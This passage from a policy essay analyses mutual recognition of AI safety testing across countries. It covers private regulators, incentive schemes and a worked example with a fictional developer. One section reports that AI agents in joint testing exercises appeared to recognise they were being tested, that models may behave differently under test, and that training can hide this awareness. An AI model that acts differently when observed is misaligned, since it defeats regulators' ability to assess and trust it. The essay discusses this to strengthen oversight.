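In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators. A government would set the required outcome, and every company in the field would have to hire a licensed regulator and could later switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would check that they all achieved the outcome.

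One regulator could hold licences from several countries. In the article's example, seven regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-style panels of people. Canada licenses all seven, Japan licenses all except the jury regulator, and the United Arab Emirates licenses all except the data auditors. A company that hires a data auditor can sell in Canada and Japan, while one that hires a statistical tester can sell in all three. The tester may still have to apply a different target in each country.

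This gives companies much of the convenience of a passport without a treaty. For frontier models, the article suggests licensing the companies that test whether a model would help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts would decide which testers' methods justified high confidence that a model wouldn't.

A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it can't judge a regulator of biological risks this way, because the outcome that matters is an attack that hasn't happened. Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition among regulators is unlikely to last if only two or three companies need one, and few companies develop frontier models. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators.

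*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), an earlier version of the proposal, drew hopeful lessons from private certification of medical devices, but the breast implant fraud is a reason to be less hopeful. Both versions discuss the failures of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and of the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The 2026 article concludes that governments would need well-funded oversight of the private regulators.

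### Paying regulators to be careful

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a market with one government, 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator chooses to be careful or careless. Being careful costs 1 extra unit and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless regulator catches nobody. Companies see this choice before they decide whether to develop AI safely, and those that skip safety work move faster. Over time, regulators and companies tend to copy their highest-earning peers.

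The government can't see which regulators are careful, at least not directly, so it has to base rewards on something else. It can pay a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company a regulator catches. Or it can use what the paper calls vigilant incentives, paying 1.2 for every company a regulator oversees and taking the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives a regulator's profit under each scheme.

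| What companies do | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careless regulator is always better off than a careful one. A larger bounty would help only briefly, because companies start to behave when regulators are careful, and then there is nobody to catch. Vigilant incentives reward care in the last row, where a careful regulator changes what companies do. They work less well if companies ignore the regulator, because even a careful regulator then often loses its payment. If companies are always safe, vigilant incentives can also make regulators complacent, and unsafe behaviour may then return.

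The scheme assumes that the government finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it discovers only one miss in five, a careless regulator keeps its payment four times out of five, and the payment has to exceed 5, instead of 1, to make care worthwhile. A government that hires private regulators therefore still needs good testers of its own, as Bova and colleagues also conclude.

The paper finds that a government regulator with the same detection rate as a private one would prevent more unsafe behaviour, but would also slow companies down when risks were low enough for society to prefer speed. It adds that this drawback matters little once the harm to outsiders is large. For frontier AI, that weakens the paper's main argument for private regulators over public ones.

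The results also depend on all companies facing equally careful regulators, which may not be the case if countries have different requirements. Tern could then look for a host that tolerates careless regulators. A small host has little reason to pay 1.2 for vigilance that mostly protects foreigners, so the countries where Tern sells its model would probably have to pay for it.

### California's example of deference

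California's SB 53 already allows limited deference to another government's rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law, as published on CounselStack, lets the office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent.

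A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. If it doesn't follow the standard, it also violates California's law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions. A passport could usefully copy both features. The first lets California accept another government's rule without giving up its own power to punish, and the second prevents officials from continuing to accept a rule that has become too weak.

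The provision covers only incident reports, so it doesn't show how one government could rely on another's tests. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law for lacking a systematic way to verify whether companies keep their safety commitments. California also has an advantage over the federation in Tern's case, since several leading developers have their main offices there.

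### What would the certificate cover?

An assessment could certify a version of Tern's model, Tern's safety procedures, or the supervision in its host country (here, the mountain republic).

| What the certificate covers | What the federation learns | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the model | How that version performed on particular tests | Changes that Tern makes afterwards |
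| Tern's safety procedures | How Tern decides whether to release a model | A dangerous model that Tern released by the book |
| The republic's supervision | Whether the republic has suitable laws, staff and powers | A mistake about one model |

The federation mainly wants to know about the model, so the passport should attach to a particular version. Certifying only the republic would be like letting every aircraft from a country land because its aviation authority is competent. Sound procedures and good supervision should still be conditions for getting a passport, because Tern will change the model after the test and someone must be able to stop Tern from selling it.

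### Why test results travel badly

A limit means little unless it specifies how hard testers must try, because two honest laboratories can apply the same limit to the same model and disagree. In the earlier example, Tern's model gave usable help with 1 in 300 requests for a cyberattack, and the republic allowed 1 in 100. Suppose a laboratory got this figure by making each request once. An attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If ten tries are independent, the model eventually helps with about 1 request in 30, or 1 − (299/300)^10, which exceeds the limit. The result can also change if testers give the model better tools, more time or extra training.

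Government AI institutes have begun to study such differences together. In their first joint exercise, they tested a model on two software platforms, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The first lesson listed in NIST's account is the effect of small differences in method.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which covered AI agents and involved institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. The exercise measured how often human reviewers disagreed with AI models that judged the same behaviour, but not how often two institutes reach the same verdict on a model. Depending on the language, human reviewers disagreed with one AI judge 15–36% of the time and with the other 23–41% of the time, and the AI judges were usually more lenient.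 The human reviewers weren't always consistent either. For example, the institutes had to discuss whether an agent does anything wrong by sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Faulty tests were another problem. In the cybersecurity part, a search for signs of technical faults flagged 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In a test for dangerous abilities, such faults make a model look safer than it is.

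Each model also faced only 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language. If a model passed all 156 and the tasks were randomly chosen, testers could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 50. To be as confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

A good test result can soon be out of date. Canadian testers found that hidden malicious instructions succeeded less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An ordinary upgrade could therefore invalidate a certificate even if Tern did not change the model's safeguards.

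Secrecy makes it harder for one country to check another's work. SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. Rules on military and security uses of AI are often unpublished, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that outsiders can't tell whether a rule is missing or secret. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the atomic energy agency, which lets only a few staff see sensitive intelligence, though they don't expect this to persuade governments to share everything.

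The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. In the English part of the joint exercise, agents appeared at least seven times to know that they were in a simulation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that a developer can see how its model behaves in both tests and ordinary use, while regulators may see only the tests. It warns that testing could then become "safety theatre" and encourage a race to the bottom. Training can also make a model less likely to mention that it has noticed a test, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. A foreign authority would need records of how the model behaves with real customers, and perhaps only the developer has them.

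### One model, two countries

Suppose Tern moves its registration from the island to the mountain republic, which supervises the company and tests its next model. Tern wants to sell the model in the federation from its own servers. The republic and the federation could agree on the following arrangement.

The federation and the republic begin with common minimum tests. The model may help with at most 1 in 1,000 cyberattack requests, with ten tries at each request. The laboratory tests the model with and without its safeguards, and a third of the questions are hidden from Tern beforehand. The federation can add its own tests, but the republic can't drop any of the common ones.

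Before the republic can join, testers from the federation and other participating countries watch its laboratory carry out a complete assessment. They also ask whether the republic could halt Tern's sales immediately and whether it has ever halted sales before. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, similarly looks for joint investigations and decisions about foreign AI companies as well as signed agreements. The testers return every two years, or sooner if something goes wrong.

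Tern pays for the test through a common fund, which chooses the laboratory. The fund holds back part of the laboratory's fee for a year and keeps it if the laboratory missed something that the common tests should have found. This applies the vigilant incentive without relying on the republic to pay for it.

Tern's first version fails because it helps with 1 request in 30. Tern strengthens the safeguards, and the second version gives no usable help with any of 3,000 requests. The federation receives the full records, a digital fingerprint of the version tested, and secure access to rerun the tests and compare them with samples of real use, from which Tern removes customers' personal details. The certificate covers only this version, so the laboratory must test the model again if Tern retrains it or gives it new tools. Smaller changes need only a short set of tests.

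The federation then makes spot checks. It would do better to rerun a random tenth of the tests on every model than to retest a few models thoroughly, because there are so few models to choose from. If the republic had approved ten models, two of them wrongly, a federation that retested three at random would miss both bad ones 47% of the time. The 300 requests rerun on each model would almost certainly expose one that helped with 1 in 30, though they would miss one that helped with 1 in 300 more than a third of the time.

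Six weeks after the launch, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers. Because lives are at risk, Tern must tell both authorities within 24 hours, and it must tell them at the same time so that the republic can't delay the news. The federation can suspend the model that day without first asking the republic, which a country with doubts about a foreign investment fund with a passport can't do. The federation must give the republic its evidence, and the suspension ends after 30 days unless a panel from several participating countries confirms it. This deadline makes it harder for the federation to use a safety scare to protect its own companies.

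A suspension works only if Tern can switch the model off, so the passport should exclude models that anyone can download.

The governments also have to decide who pays for damage. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* notes that it is still unclear whether the developer, the business using an agent or nobody is liable when the agent causes harm. As a condition of the passport, Tern accepts the jurisdiction of the federation's courts and keeps insurance or assets there. A careless laboratory loses the money held back and its right to test. Unlimited liability would bankrupt almost any laboratory after a major attack and might drive the best ones out of the business. No insurance policy would cover the worst disasters, so the power to suspend has to come first.

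### Could a small host staff this?

Suppose a full assessment takes 24 person-months of specialist work and companies in the republic release six new models a year. That is 144 person-months a year, or 12 full-time people. But a virologist can't stand in for a cybersecurity expert. If the republic needs at least five people in each of four subjects, it has to employ 20, plus perhaps ten lawyers and security staff. At $400,000 each, including overheads, these 30 people would cost $12 million a year. The EU's AI Office had only 36 people in its model evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began.

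A rich small jurisdiction could afford this, but it would have more trouble recruiting the specialists, whom AI companies also want, and keeping them busy if Tern were its only frontier developer. Independence could be even harder to secure, because an official who halts Tern's sales may lose the republic its largest taxpayer, and training more testers doesn't remove that pressure.

The republic could instead share a laboratory with other small hosts or use the inspection service that Trager and colleagues propose. Outsiders would do the technical work, and the republic would mainly contribute its legal power over Tern. This is probably a better arrangement, since the republic has the least reason to look hard for dangers that threaten people abroad. It would still need officials who could understand an alarming result and act on it the same day.

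### Is a passport worth having?

One argument against any passport is that frontier models are few enough for a large market to test each one itself. A passport also spreads mistakes, because a danger one laboratory misses reaches every participating country. If the federation relies on the republic for several years, it may lose the skilled testers it needs for spot checks. Companies that have built their business around the passport will lobby to keep it, even when the tests no longer find much.

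The economic models described earlier also favour common rules over mutual recognition when outsiders bear the harm. The arrangement between the republic and the federation is consistent with this because it sets a common limit, but agreeing on the limit and the test methods would take most of the work. Governments might never reach agreement for risks on which their values differ.

Repeated testing, however, wastes the time of staff who are hard to recruit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies won't want to give each institute access in a different way or go through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. It suggests that institutes could specialise, for instance with one studying biological risks and another studying the internal workings of models.

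Suppose ten countries each spend 24 specialist-months on the same assessment of Tern's model, for a total of 240. If they shared one 24-month set of common tests and each spent four months on its own checks, they would need only 64. The other 176 could go to difficult tests that nobody currently has time for. Ten laboratories running the same flawed test will mostly make the same mistake, so running it fewer times loses little safety. Countries without any testers would also gain, since they could see results they couldn't have produced themselves.

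This is a good argument for sharing tests, but most of the saving doesn't require a passport. The ten countries could share the evidence from one assessment and still decide separately whether to admit the model. Tern would avoid nine rounds of near-identical tests, though it couldn't count on entering all ten markets. A passport would add an automatic right to sell, but that right would also make a lax host worth moving to. Governments could start with something like the registry that *The Evaluation Differential* proposes, where institutes would record which safety claims they had audited and under what restrictions.
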